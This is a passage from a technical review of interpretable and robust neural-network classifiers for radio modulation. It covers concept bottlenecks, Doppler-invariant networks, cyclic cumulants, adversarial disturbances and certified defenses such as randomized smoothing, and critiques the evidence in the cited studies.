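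An engineer could also attach that table to the ordinary network. Whenever the network output "QPSK", the table would add "digital, phase modulated, order 4". This explanation would look the same as the bottleneck's, but it wouldn't show how the network classified the signal. A correct set of five values therefore doesn't show that the bottleneck measured any of them, because it could have recognized QPSK by a shortcut and then output the matching values.

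Koh and colleagues used both kinds of label. Radiologists graded each x-ray separately, so two patients with equally severe arthritis can have different labels. In the bird photographs, every bird of a species got the same attributes, as Wong and McPherson did for modulations. When Margeloiu and colleagues drew heat maps for the bird models, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. They add that heat maps may be poorly suited to the question.

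However, a bottleneck can make a classifier less reliant on background. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images that paired each bird species with its own kind of background, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 percent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48 percent. Several species share an attribute such as a black wing, so that attribute appeared against several backgrounds in training, and the model could not identify it from any single background.

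Some of the radio concepts are protected in the same way because several classes share them. Five of the modulations carry data in their phase, so a quirk of the simulated QPSK signals can't by itself predict the phase value. But orders 4, 8, 16 and 64 each belong to exactly one class. "Order 4" and "QPSK" therefore label the same training signals, and any shortcut that predicts one predicts the other. The order is also the only value that separates QPSK from 8PSK, or 16QAM from 64QAM, and these are the pairs that are hard to tell apart.

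### Six unfamiliar modulations

Signals from outside the nine classes are a better test, because the network can't have memorized their values. Wong and McPherson ran the independent version's first network on six new types. They did not test whether the classifier could name these types, which would require retraining the second network with their names and property values. They left that for future work.

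The analog, amplitude and phase outputs continued to work well. This is encouraging but not decisive, because 32QAM resembles the two QAM types used in training. A network that misclassified it as 64QAM would still output "digital, amplitude and phase modulated".

The frequency and order outputs got worse, and the hardest signals were wideband FM, MSK and GFSK, the only three of the six that carry their message in the frequency. MSK uses a smaller frequency spacing than any FSK signal in training, which might explain the error. Errors on wideband FM are harder to explain this way, because its frequency varies more than that of the narrowband FM used in training, and this should have made it easier to identify for an output that measured the variation. The frequency output seems to have learned what the training set's FSK and FM signals look like rather than frequency modulation in general.

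Another easy test would use on-off keying, which sends data by switching the carrier on and off. It is digital, has order 2, and changes the amplitude without changing the phase. None of the nine classes has that combination, so a network that matches the signal to a familiar class and outputs that class's properties would get at least one value wrong.

### Measured quantities in the bottleneck

Wong and McPherson's simulator also varied some properties within each class, including the frequency offset and the number of samples per symbol. The bottleneck doesn't include these properties, although correct labels would have been available for every signal because the simulator set the values.

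An output for frequency offset would be better evidence of what the network has learned than one for phase modulation. Two QPSK signals can have different offsets, so the network can't get the right value by recognizing QPSK. An engineer could also shift a signal's frequency by a known amount and check that the output moves by the same amount. The same applies to the symbol rate, which an engineer can change by generating the same message at a different speed.

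The drawback is that symbol rate and offset don't identify the modulation. QPSK and 8PSK can share both, so the bottleneck would also need measurements that separate them, such as cumulants. Engineers already have formulas for those and wouldn't need a neural network to estimate them. A mixed bottleneck could combine measured quantities with the five labels, but the order output could still rely on a shortcut even if the offset output were perfectly accurate.

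### Later work with radio concepts

Concept bottlenecks remain rare in radio. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on them and found that over 80 percent used only images. They distinguish a concept's meaning from its grounding, which is how a model connects it to patterns in the data. The concepts in Wong and McPherson's classifier have clear meanings, but their grounding remains in doubt.

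In *Towards Interpretable PolSAR Image Classification*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) tied concept labels more closely to measurement, though for radar images of land instead of communication signals. Standard formulas split a radar echo into scattering from flat surfaces, from corners such as where a wall meets the ground, and from vegetation. The researchers calculated these parts for hand-picked patches of six land types and turned the results into concept labels. For example, one kind of scattering counts as dominant if it makes up at least 40 percent of the total and leads the next by at least 10 percentage points. The labels therefore come from physics, but they describe a land type rather than an individual patch. The researchers also replaced the second network with one they can write out as a formula.

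*Large Language Models Can Perform Automatic Modulation Classification* (Rostami, Faysal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a program calculates statistics from each signal's samples and rounds them to coarse symbols, and a language model uses these symbols to name the modulation. The rounding reduces how much hidden information the statistics can carry. But the system also retrieves similar examples using a neural network's internal values, so the answer doesn't depend on the readable statistics alone. When the noise was a thousand times as strong as the signal, those internal values became useless and accuracy fell to chance.

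*Compositional Zero-Shot Recognition based on Tangent Space Disentanglement for Composite Modulation Signals* (2026) covers signals that nest one modulation inside another. Its method identifies the inner and outer types separately, so it can name a pair that was missing from training. If each inner type appears with several outer types in training, the inner label alone does not identify the whole class, a protection that Wong and McPherson's order value lacks.

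Other systems describe signal properties in words. In *Seeing Radio* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes pictures and answers in text, names the modulation from plots and writes out its reasons. The plots have no axes, so the model can't read the answer from axis labels. But its choice of modulation need not depend on the written reasons, whereas the bottleneck makes the label depend on the five values. A model can also state a property without measuring it. In *RF-Analyzer* (2026), a general-purpose vision-language model that estimated a signal's bandwidth from a picture of the spectrum often relied on the accompanying metadata, especially if the signal was hard to see.

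## Classifiers with physical knowledge built in

Wong and McPherson fixed the list of properties their classifier had to output, but the network still learned how to compute them during training. Other designers start from a physical effect they can write as an equation, such as a shift in frequency, and build the network so that this effect cannot change its output.

A Doppler shift is a change in frequency caused by relative motion between the transmitter and the receiver. In the samples, it looks the same as a carrier frequency offset. A shift of f turns per sample rotates sample n by fn turns, multiplying it by e^(j2πfn).

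A simple calculation removes most of the effect. Multiply each sample by the complex conjugate of the previous one (the same number with the sign of Q reversed). After a shift, the product becomes

x[n] e^(j2πfn) · x\*[n−1] e^(−j2πf(n−1)) = x[n] x\*[n−1] e^(j2πf)

The exponent no longer contains n, so every product is rotated by the same angle. Multiplying each product by the conjugate of the one before it removes that angle too. A network that received only these second products could not respond to f, however it was trained.

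The drawback is more noise, because each product contains the noise of two samples. For a signal of constant amplitude at an SNR of 0 dB, the noise in the first product already has three times the power of the useful part.

### A network that cannot respond to a Doppler shift

Bagchi and Hutchenson (2025), in *Doppler Invariant CNN for Signal Classification*, use a method that avoids these products. The US Air Force supported the work, which is meant for monitoring spectrum in contested environments. The classifier takes 128 IQ samples and chooses among seven types of interference: a steady tone, a hopping tone, a chirp, noise in part of the band, BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK.

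The samples first go through a Fourier transform, which gives the signal's strength and phase at N evenly spaced frequencies, called bins. If the shift is exactly m bins, every value moves m places along the list, and values pushed off the end reappear at the start:

X′[k] = X[(k − m) mod N]

Convolutional layers then slide four-bin filters across the frequencies. Each filter does the same arithmetic at every position, so its outputs also move m places and are otherwise unchanged.

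Networks usually become sensitive to shifts when they shorten the list of values after a convolutional layer. If a network always keeps the first, third and fifth values, a shift of one bin changes which values it keeps. Bagchi and Hutchenson instead use adaptive polyphase sampling, which divides the list into s interleaved groups and keeps the group with the most energy. With s = 2, the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 splits into (1, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 6), and the layer keeps (2, 4, 6). After a shift of one place, the list 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 splits into (6, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 5), and the layer keeps the same three values.

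After three rounds of filtering and sampling, the network averages each filter's output over all the remaining frequencies. An average doesn't depend on order, so this step removes any remaining dependence on m. A final layer turns the 16 averages into seven scores.

By the theorem, a shift leaves the output exactly the same if the shift is a whole number of bins and the length of the list entering every sampling layer is divisible by s. If the length isn't divisible by s, the output can change. For example, when s is 2, the layer splits the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into (1, 3, 5) and (2, 4) and keeps the first group. After a shift, the list is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, which the layer splits into (5, 2, 4) and (1, 3). It keeps (5, 2, 4), which has a different average from (1, 3, 5).

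The proof also assumes that the filters wrap around from the last frequency to the first. If the network instead pads the end of the frequency list with zeros, the outputs there would differ slightly after a shift. The paper doesn't specify which padding the network uses.

In a test with a shift of 20 bins, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places for all seven types. Real shifts rarely equal a whole number of bins, and a fractional shift spreads each frequency's energy over neighboring bins. Bagchi and Hutchenson therefore add zeros to both ends of the signal before the transform, which makes the bins narrower and brings any shift closer to a whole number of them. They tried 124 combinations of padding and s. The table compares the network that used the most stable combination with an ordinary convolutional network on random shifts of 1 to 5,000 Hz. Neither network had trained on shifted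 signals.

| Signal | Ordinary, no shift | Ordinary, shifted | Invariant, no shift | Invariant, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chirp | 95% | 4% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Hopping tone | 90% | 90% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Tone | 96% | 60% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Noise | 96% | 97% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| BPSK | 89% | 5% | 57.7% | 58.5% |
| QPSK | 38% | 24% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| 8PSK | 43% | 50% | 26.5% | 25.4% |
| Average | 78% | 47% | 66.9% | 67.2% |

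The invariant network's accuracy hardly changes, while the ordinary one loses nearly all its ability to recognize chirps and BPSK. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the stability of the invariant network in this table, which was only measured. That network has s = 4 and 280 zeros at each end, so the lists entering its three sampling layers have 688, 172 and 43 values, and 43 isn't divisible by 4. A version with s = 2 and 200 zeros at each end does meet the theorem's condition and was almost as stable. Its accuracy changes added up to 5.2 percentage points over the seven types, compared with 4.8 for the network in the table and 233 for the ordinary one.

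Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the QPSK row shows. The network identifies about 8 percent of QPSK signals, while guessing among seven types would identify 14 percent. The proof that a shift can't change the label holds even when the label is wrong. It also rules out a chirp's absolute frequency as the evidence the network uses to recognize it, but doesn't establish what the network uses instead.

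Bagchi and Hutchenson suspect that working in the frequency domain causes the poor results on phase modulation. The short filters probably contribute too, because a last-layer filter in the network in the table covers at most 64 of the 688 bins. A BPSK spectrum differs from a QPSK spectrum mainly in having matching halves on either side of its center, and a filter that covers only part of a wide signal can't compare the two halves.

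The ordinary network is also a weak baseline because it was not trained on signals with random frequency shifts, which is a common practice. With that training, it might have tolerated the shifts and kept its higher accuracy on BPSK. Bagchi and Hutchenson argue that adding shifted examples inflates the dataset and leaves engineers unsure how many are enough, which is a fair point in favor of a proof. But without a comparison to a network trained this way, it is unclear whether the proof justifies losing 11 percentage points of average accuracy on unshifted signals.

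### Cyclic cumulants

A frequency offset spoils the cumulant C42 by rotating the squared samples of a BPSK signal. A cyclic cumulant undoes that rotation before averaging. The simplest version is

C(α) = average of x[n]² e^(−j2παn)

For clean BPSK with one sample per symbol and an offset of f, x[n]² equals e^(j2π(2f)n). Setting α to 2f cancels the rotation, so the average is 1. A different offset changes the α at which this value occurs, but not the value itself.

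The symbol rate leaves a similar trace. PySDR's *Cyclostationary Processing*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that the statistics of most real radio signals change periodically over time. A transmitter sends symbols at regular intervals, so products of samples repeat at that rate. In general, cyclic cumulants can be nonzero at the frequencies

α = (n − 2m)f₀ ± k/T₀

Here n is the number of samples multiplied together, m is how many are conjugated, f₀ is the offset, 1/T₀ is the symbol rate, and k is a whole number. The formulas for higher orders also subtract products of lower-order averages, as the formula for C42 does.

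Snoap, Popescu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Capsule Networks and Cyclic Cumulants*, gave a neural network cyclic cumulants instead of the samples. They used orders 2, 4 and 6, which gives 15 combinations of n and m, and up to 11 frequencies for each, or 165 numbers in all. Their program first estimates the offset and symbol rate from the signal. It then raises each cumulant to the power 2/n and scales it to a signal power of 1. Doubling a signal's amplitude multiplies a fourth-order cumulant by 16 and a sixth-order one by 64, so without these steps the network would receive numbers on very different scales.

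The classifier is a capsule network, a shallow convolutional network with a separate branch for each modulation. Latshaw, Popescu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Capsule Networks to Classify Digitally Modulated Signals with Raw I/Q Data*, had already trained one directly on IQ samples, so the two kinds of input could be compared on the same signals.

### One dataset for training, another for testing

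Both teams used two public datasets of 112,000 simulated signals each, with the same eight modulations. Each signal has 32,768 samples, 256 times as many as a signal in RadioML2016.10a. The datasets differ mainly in frequency offset, which rotates the signals at most once every 1,000 samples in one dataset and at least once every 100 in the other.

The first accuracy column in the table covers signals from the training dataset. The IQ figures come from Snoap's (2023) dissertation, *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals*, which reports both sets of experiments.

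| Classifier | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule network, IQ samples | 97.5% | 23.7% |
| Capsule network, cyclic cumulants, trained on small offsets | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Capsule network, cyclic cumulants, trained on large offsets | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| Nearest theoretical cumulants, no training | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Guessing would score 12.5 percent. The IQ network scores highest of the four on held-back signals from the training dataset, so an engineer who tested only on those signals would have chosen it. On the other dataset, it scores lower than a formula that needs no training.

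The cumulant networks pass this test because two signals that differ only in offset and noise have the same cyclic cumulants apart from measurement error, so the trained layers receive almost the same 165 numbers. This holds only if the program estimates the offset very precisely. For the sixth-order cumulant with no conjugates, α is 6f₀, so any error in f₀ is multiplied by six. Over 32,768 samples, an error in f₀ of about five millionths of a turn per sample brings the average to zero.

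### Why the IQ network failed

Snoap and colleagues ask why networks trained on IQ samples don't learn something like cyclic cumulants on their own. They speculate that it is because engineers borrowed the networks from image recognition, where a filter can search for the part of a picture that contains the object. A radio signal has no such part, because "the whole sequence has a BPSK nature". BPSK and QPSK differ in the probability distribution of their symbols, and estimating that distribution requires multiplying samples together. The team thinks that layers of linear filters are poorly suited to this and that the network's structure has to change, because no amount of extra training will fix the problem.

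In the dissertation, Snoap built squaring, cubing and Fourier transform steps into a network that takes IQ samples. Squaring a clean BPSK signal removes its message and leaves a steady tone at twice the carrier frequency offset, which the Fourier transform turns into a single peak. Because these steps are built in, the network doesn't have to learn them during training.

The structural argument is plausible but goes further than the evidence. A convolutional network isn't purely linear, since it sets negative values to zero after each layer, and enough of these steps can approximate a square over a limited range. Training may not have required it to learn one. Over 25 samples, a signal from the dataset with small offsets turns by at most 9 degrees, compared with at least 90 degrees in the other dataset, so short filters can work on the first dataset as if the constellation were still. Cues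 that depend on a nearly still constellation would give an excellent score on the first dataset and fail on the second, whatever the network was capable of learning.

Training the same network on signals with random frequency shifts would help to decide between these explanations. If its accuracy on the other dataset recovered, the training signals were the problem. Snoap and colleagues object that offsets and symbol rates can take infinitely many values, so no dataset can include them all. But a network can interpolate between the values in its training data, and their 2023 paper doesn't include an experiment to test how well it does so.

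### Green learning

In *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning*, Yu, Chen and Kuo (2026) replaced the entire deep network with what they call green learning, a sequence of small steps that an engineer can inspect individually. The method also needs little computation.

The first step draws the 128 samples as a constellation diagram and as a graph. The graph links each sample to its nearest neighbors on the diagram and to the samples just before and after it. Clean BPSK gives two tight clusters, while 64QAM spreads the links over a grid. The second step calculates features with no trained parameters, including cumulants, histograms of phase changes, and measures of how tightly connected the graph is. The third step adds weighted sums of these features, chosen to separate the modulations. In the last step, one classifier estimates which of five SNR bands the signal belongs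 to, and five others, each trained on one band, identify the modulation. If the first classifier gives two bands weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the final answer combines the outputs of those bands' classifiers in the same proportion.

On RadioML2016.10a, accuracy was 53.7 percent with fixed statistics alone, 59.8 percent with graph features alone, and 66.1 percent with the full system. The table compares the full system with two small neural networks, KADNet and LENet-M.

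| Classifier | −20 to −2 dB | 0 to 18 dB | Overall | Parameters | Operations per signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green learning | 43.4% | 88.8% | 66.1% | 178,000 | 2.9 million |
| KADNet | 36.9% | 92.5% | 64.7% | 345,000 | 12.5 million |
| LENet-M | 35.9% | 93.4% | 64.6% | 56,000 | 1.9 million |

Green learning's whole advantage comes from noisy signals, where the system is still wrong more than half the time. On clean signals it is 4.6 percentage points behind LENet-M, which is also smaller and needs less computation. MobileRaT-B, a transformer that uses far more computation, scored 65.9 percent overall with 92.3 million operations. Green learning therefore needs little computation for its accuracy, but an engineer who cares mostly about reducing computation or about clean signals could do better with a neural network.

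Some steps of the system are easier to inspect than others. Anyone can check the formula for a cumulant. The last step uses decision trees, and each tree is easy to read because it applies at most three yes-or-no tests to the features. But the published parameter counts correspond to about 2,200 trees for each SNR band, or 11,000 in total, and nobody can follow a decision through that many. Yu and colleagues found that the weighted sums from the third step ranked highest in importance at both low and high SNR. Each sum combines between 64 and 512 features, so a radio engineer would not recognize the trees' most important inputs.

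A frequency offset rotates later samples further than earlier ones, which also weakens one of the physical arguments for Yu and colleagues' system. They build a second graph from amplitude and phase because, they argue, an offset shifts all the phases equally. That describes a fixed rotation, which leaves distances on the ordinary diagram unchanged too. If an offset turns the signal once in 128 samples, two identical symbols 64 samples apart end up on opposite sides of the diagram, and the graph may no longer link them. The system might tolerate offsets anyway, but the experiments don't show whether it does, because all the training and test signals come from the same dataset. It could be tested on a second dataset with different offsets, the test that revealed the IQ network's weakness.

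### The case against fixed features

Engineers turned to neural networks partly because fixed features had fallen short, for reasons that still apply. First, a summary discards information. On unfamiliar offsets, the cumulant network trained on large offsets was more than 99 percent accurate on five of the eight modulations, but only 74 percent on 256QAM and 62.3 percent on 64QAM, whose cumulants are similar. The IQ network must have done better on these two within its own dataset, where it scored 97.5 percent overall. Each modulation makes up an eighth of the signals, so even if all the errors had fallen on one modulation, the network would have classified about 80 percent of those signals correctly. The samples evidently contain useful information that the 165 numbers don't, although part of it could be specific to that simulation.

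Designing fixed features also takes expertise. Snoap and colleagues' program goes through eight steps before it calculates any cumulants. It has to match each signal to one of five frequency patterns, and someone had to know that BPSK leaves a different pattern from QPSK or 8PSK. Bagchi and Hutchenson, who build in one piece of physics themselves, argue that hand-picked features don't scale to the much larger range of signals and channel effects in real use. Adding a new signal type to a cumulant classifier may require new theory as well as the new recordings a network would need.

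The most serious failures happen when the assumed model of the signal is wrong. The cumulants that Snoap and colleagues use don't change with the offset if the received signal is the transmitted one, shifted and rotated, plus noise. Echoes break that assumption and change the cumulants, and the team lists random multipath channels among the problems for future work. Real Doppler shifts also differ from the ones in Bagchi and Hutchenson's theorem, where a signal that moves past one edge of the band reappears at the other. In practice, the receiver's filter cuts it off.

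When the physical model is wrong, engineers can at least check the places where it fails. If the estimated symbol rate is wrong, the cumulants that depend on it will be close to zero, and a program can detect this before the network gives an answer. The untrained classifier in Snoap and colleagues' comparison has a similar safeguard and outputs "unknown" when no theoretical pattern is close enough. The capsule network that replaced it is about ten percentage points more accurate but can't output "unknown".

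Bagchi and Hutchenson hope to add invariance to time shifts, jamming and fading, but leave open whether one invariance would undermine another. Each invariance also removes evidence that the network could use to tell signals apart. For example, a network whose output stayed the same however the signal was filtered could not distinguish noise in one part of the band from noise across all of it, because a filter can turn one into the other.

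## Small deliberate disturbances and provable limits

Bagchi and Hutchenson made their network insensitive to one kind of change, a shift in frequency, but an attacker can choose any kind. Anyone who knows a network's parameters can calculate a weak extra signal, called an adversarial disturbance, that changes the label the network assigns.

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, measured how weak a deliberate disturbance can be and still mislead a classifier. Their small convolutional network correctly identified all the signals in a simulated set of 16 digital modulations at an SNR of 20 dB. A disturbance 20 dB below the signal, or a hundredth of its power, cut accuracy to 4.8 percent, which is worse than guessing. On RadioML2016.10a, ordinary noise had to be 28 dB stronger than the disturbance, or about 630 times as powerful,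 to reduce accuracy by a similar amount. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (2024) reports the same contrast between deliberate disturbances and ordinary noise for networks that identify long-range, low-power radios.

These are laboratory results, and a real channel makes an attack harder. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) found in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* that a disturbance designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* that conventional attacks often lose their effect over random channels, so tests that ignore the channel give inaccurate estimates of the danger. The laboratory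 results still matter for understanding what a network has learned, even if nobody could reproduce them over the air.

### What the fragility suggests about features

The lowest-power way to make a QPSK signal look like BPSK is to move each symbol toward the nearest BPSK position. This is also the efficient way to fool the best possible classifier if Gaussian noise is the only impairment. Maroto and colleagues calculated a disturbance meant to raise their network's BPSK score and plotted its effect on one BPSK signal and one QPSK signal. Most symbols did not move toward the BPSK positions. The researchers infer that the network relies on accidental correlations in the training data rather than on the symbol positions an expert would use.

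Two plotted signals are weak evidence, and another of their experiments complicates the inference. They compared two neural networks with a cumulant-based classifier on BPSK, QPSK, 16QAM and 64QAM signals only. The table shows accuracy under disturbances of three strengths, given in decibels below the signal.

| Classifier | No disturbance | 25 dB below | 20 dB below | 15 dB below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
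| Small convolutional network | 100% | 50.0% | 48.5% | 25.9% |
| ResNet | 100% | 39.3% | 27.9% | 15.2% |
| Cumulants | 97.7% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The cumulant classifier uses only features that experts chose, yet it did worst at every disturbance strength. A cumulant is an average, so the effects of noise on individual samples cancel, but a deliberate disturbance can push the samples so that the effects add up. For clean 16QAM, a disturbance 20 dB below the signal can shift C42 by about 0.2, while the values for 16QAM and 64QAM differ by only 0.06. A classifier can therefore be fragile even when experts would recognize its features. The direction the symbols move is better evidence about a classifier's features than the size of the drop in accuracy.

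In a second paper, *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) repeated the plots after adversarial training, which means retraining a network on disturbed signals. The symbols now moved further toward the BPSK positions. The researchers conclude that retrained networks learn features closer to the theoretically best ones, but this evidence again comes from two signals. On a harder dataset with 24 modulations, retraining raised a ResNet's accuracy from 17.7 to 32.5 percent under a disturbance 20 dB below the signal, but lowered it from 60.8 to 36.1 percent on undisturbed signals.

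On RadioML2016.10a, retraining left a network unable to tell 16QAM from 64QAM. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the disturbance had actually turned one modulation into the other, and the geometry supports this. For a signal of unit power, a 16QAM position is typically about 0.2 from the nearest 64QAM position. A disturbance 20 dB below the signal has an amplitude of about 0.1, enough to move every symbol about halfway to that position, so a network that changes its label in response may not be making a mistake.

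### SHAP-AFT: deleting the harmful samples

In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues use explanations to guide retraining. Their method, SHAP-AFT, uses SHAP scores to find the samples through which an attack causes harm, deletes them, and retrains the classifier on the rest.

They motivate it with an idea they call "cognitive negative information". In ordinary information theory, learning Y can't, on average, increase the uncertainty about X. They replace uncertainty with the difficulty of a task, D, which an attack can increase:

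C(X;Y) = D(X) − D(X|Y)

X is the classification task and Y is the attack. D follows the network's training loss, which for one signal is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct modulation. If an attack lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.2, D rises from 0.11 to 1.61, so C is −1.50. C can be negative because D measures how badly one network performs rather than how much information the signal contains. C therefore measures only how much the attack raised the loss, and SHAP is used to locate the harm.

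The defense has three stages. First, a separate network decides whether a signal has been attacked, and signals that seem clean go straight to the original classifier. For the others, the defender takes 330 signals with known modulation and the same type of attack, calculates SHAP scores for the correct label, and adds them up at each of the 128 sample positions. A strongly negative total marks a position as harmful. Finally, the defender deletes the worst positions from every attacked signal and retrains the classifier on 2,000 attacked signals shortened in the same way.

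Dong and colleagues tested this on RadioML2016.10a signals with an SNR above 7 dB. The detector recognized about 97 percent of clean signals. Against one type of attack, SHAP-AFT raised accuracy over the undefended classifier by about 15, 38, 49 and 51 percent as the attack grew stronger. Against the strongest versions of two other types, the gains were about 25 and 34 percent. Against a fourth type, SHAP-AFT beat the other defenses by more than 20 percent.

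### Did the explanation help?

Much of that gain could come from the retraining, so Dong and colleagues also retrained the classifier on attacked signals without deleting anything. They report that SHAP-AFT did significantly better than this retraining alone, and that its lead grew as the attacks got stronger. So the deletion contributed something, but it is less clear that using SHAP to choose the samples helped.

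The experiment lacks a control that deletes the same number of positions at random. Deleting any samples changes the input that the attacker's disturbance was fitted to, which alone might weaken the disturbance. There is also no obvious reason why the same positions should be harmful in every signal. A window can start anywhere in a message, so position 40 may fall on a symbol in one signal and between symbols in another.

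One result does favor SHAP. When the defender had only 40 known signals instead of 330, which makes the ranking of positions less reliable, accuracy fell by 8.69 percent at the greatest attack strength but hardly changed at lower strengths. The choice of positions may therefore matter under strong attacks, though a comparison with random deletion would be a more direct test.

Two other checks in the paper are weaker than they look. The SHAP scores for the correct label fall as the attack gets stronger, and the scores summed by modulation resemble the table of the classifier's right and wrong answers. Both results follow largely from how SHAP scores add up. When the probability of the correct label falls, the sum of its scores must fall too, whether or not the individual scores are faithful.

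SHAP-AFT also needs a cooperative transmitter to send the known signals through the same attack. A receiver monitoring unknown radios doesn't have one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, avoid this requirement by training a network on clean signals to remove whatever doesn't resemble them. Under two types of attack, accuracy was 60 and 61 percent with the denoiser, compared with 30 and 32 percent for a classifier retrained on a different type of attack. The denoiser doesn't explain anything, and its settings involve a compromise. Accuracy on undisturbed signals varied from 38 to 80 percent across the settings tested.

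### A guarantee from a majority vote

Defenses like these have a poor record. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which researchers show that a defense works against known attacks, and stronger or better-tuned attacks later weaken it. The alternative is a certificate, which guarantees that no disturbance within a given distance can change the label.

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for any classifier, however large. A program makes many copies of a signal and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every I and Q value. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label wins. Suppose the true probability of the winning label under this noise is at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote can't change for any disturbance smaller than

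R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) restates the theorem. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. R is an ordinary distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all I and Q values. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the original network.

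With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, R is 0.23. A signal of 128 samples with unit power has a length of √128, or 11.3, by the same measure. The certificate therefore covers disturbances at least about 34 dB weaker than the signal. Ordinary noise at an SNR of 20 dB has a length of about 1.13, nearly five times the certified radius.

Ordinary noise may still leave the label unchanged. In the example, the smoothing noise is only 17 dB below the signal, yet 99 percent of the copies keep their label. A certificate has to cover every direction, including the most damaging one, and random noise rarely points that way.

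R would have to be 1.13 to certify a signal against the disturbances in the table above that are 20 dB below the signal. With p still at 0.99, σ would have to be 0.49, which puts the added noise only about 3 dB below the signal. Few classifiers could identify 64QAM 99 percent of the time under that much noise.

### Certified radio classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied smoothing to a modulation classifier, using 20 noisy copies of each signal. An attack had made the classifier label one 64QAM signal as 8PSK, but the classifier labeled all 20 noisy copies correctly. For a second 64QAM signal, the vote was 14 to 6, too close for the required 95 percent confidence, so the classifier gave no answer. Even a unanimous vote of 20 establishes only that p is at least 0.86 at that confidence, which makes R about 1.1σ.

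Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) went further in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* and calculated radii, using a small convolutional network on RadioML2016.10a, with 10,000 noisy copies per signal and 99.9 percent confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, they can only establish that p is at least 0.9993, so R can't exceed about 3.2σ. They give σ as 0.001 but also call it the variance. If 0.001 were the standard deviation, no radius could exceed 0.0032, yet they mention testing radii of 0.01 and 0.02. The 0.001 is more likely the variance, which makes σ 0.032 and the largest possible radius about 0.10, in the dataset's own units.

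They add a low-pass filter to the standard method. The clean signals have most of their energy at low frequencies, while the disturbances spread across the band, so the filter removes more of the disturbance than of the signal. With the filter and added noise, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percent under one type of attack and 18 percent under another. These gains were measured against particular attacks and are separate from the guarantee. If the filter comes before the added noise, the certified radius must be divided by the most that the filter can amplify a change, so a filter that never amplifies changes does not reduce the radius.

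The filter did badly on one class, AM-SSB, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its symmetrical design. According to Maroto and colleagues, the AM-SSB examples in this dataset contain only noise. Noise spreads across the band as the disturbances do, which may be a simpler explanation for the filter's poor result. A network that labels these examples correctly has learned to recognize noise and has learned nothing about AM-SSB.

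Formal verification instead reasons through the network's own arithmetic, which avoids the uncertainty of a vote. But Brau and colleagues note that always settling the question is NP-complete for common networks, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) obtained conclusive answers for a space application using networks with a single layer of 10 neurons. Less exhaustive methods can handle larger networks, but *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that researchers still often start with small images of handwritten digits because verification takes so much computation.

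The closest work in wireless is Le, Duong and colleagues' *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026). Their system uses three networks in a row to compress an image, send it by radio, reconstruct it and classify it. They tried to prove that the label stays correct for every combination of image blur, channel noise and deliberate disturbance within stated limits, and succeeded in 263 of 600 cases. They could prove about half of the cases when the system transmitted 16 values per image, but almost none when it transmitted 64.

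That system classifies the picture, not the radio signal. Nobody seems to have published a comparable verification of a network that detects radars, recognizes modulations or identifies transmitters. Any such proof would also have to account for the hardware's arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) warns that many tools assume exact arithmetic while real processors round their results, and that this mismatch can produce "false certificates".

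### A stable label can rest on a shortcut

If a certificate shows that no disturbance within its radius can change the label, the label doesn't depend on any property that such a disturbance could reverse. A certificate with a large enough radius would rule out the fragile cues that Maroto and colleagues suspected. But like Bagchi and Hutchenson's proof, it would not identify the cue the classifier uses instead or show that the label is correct.

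The certified distance is also small compared with the changes radio engineers expect. The table lists some of these changes for a 128-sample signal with unit power.

| Change | Distance from the original | Within R = 0.23? |
|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation of 1 degree | 0.20 | Yes |
| Ordinary noise at 20 dB SNR | 1.13 | No |
| Phase rotation of 10 degrees | 1.97 | No |
| Halving the power | 3.31 | No |

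A classifier might handle all four changes correctly, but the certificate guarantees this only for the first. For each of the others, an engineer needs a test or a proof specific to that change, like the one for frequency shifts.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can even be certified against larger disturbances than one that relies on a sound feature. Suppose a transmitter identifier uses only received power, and radio B's signal arrives with four times the power of radio A's. The signals have lengths of 11.3 and 22.6, so the identifier can set its threshold halfway, at 17.0. No disturbance smaller than 5.7 can change either label. That radius is 24 times the one in the smoothing example. But if someone moves radio B twice as far away in open air, its received power falls to a quarter and the identifier labels it as radio A.

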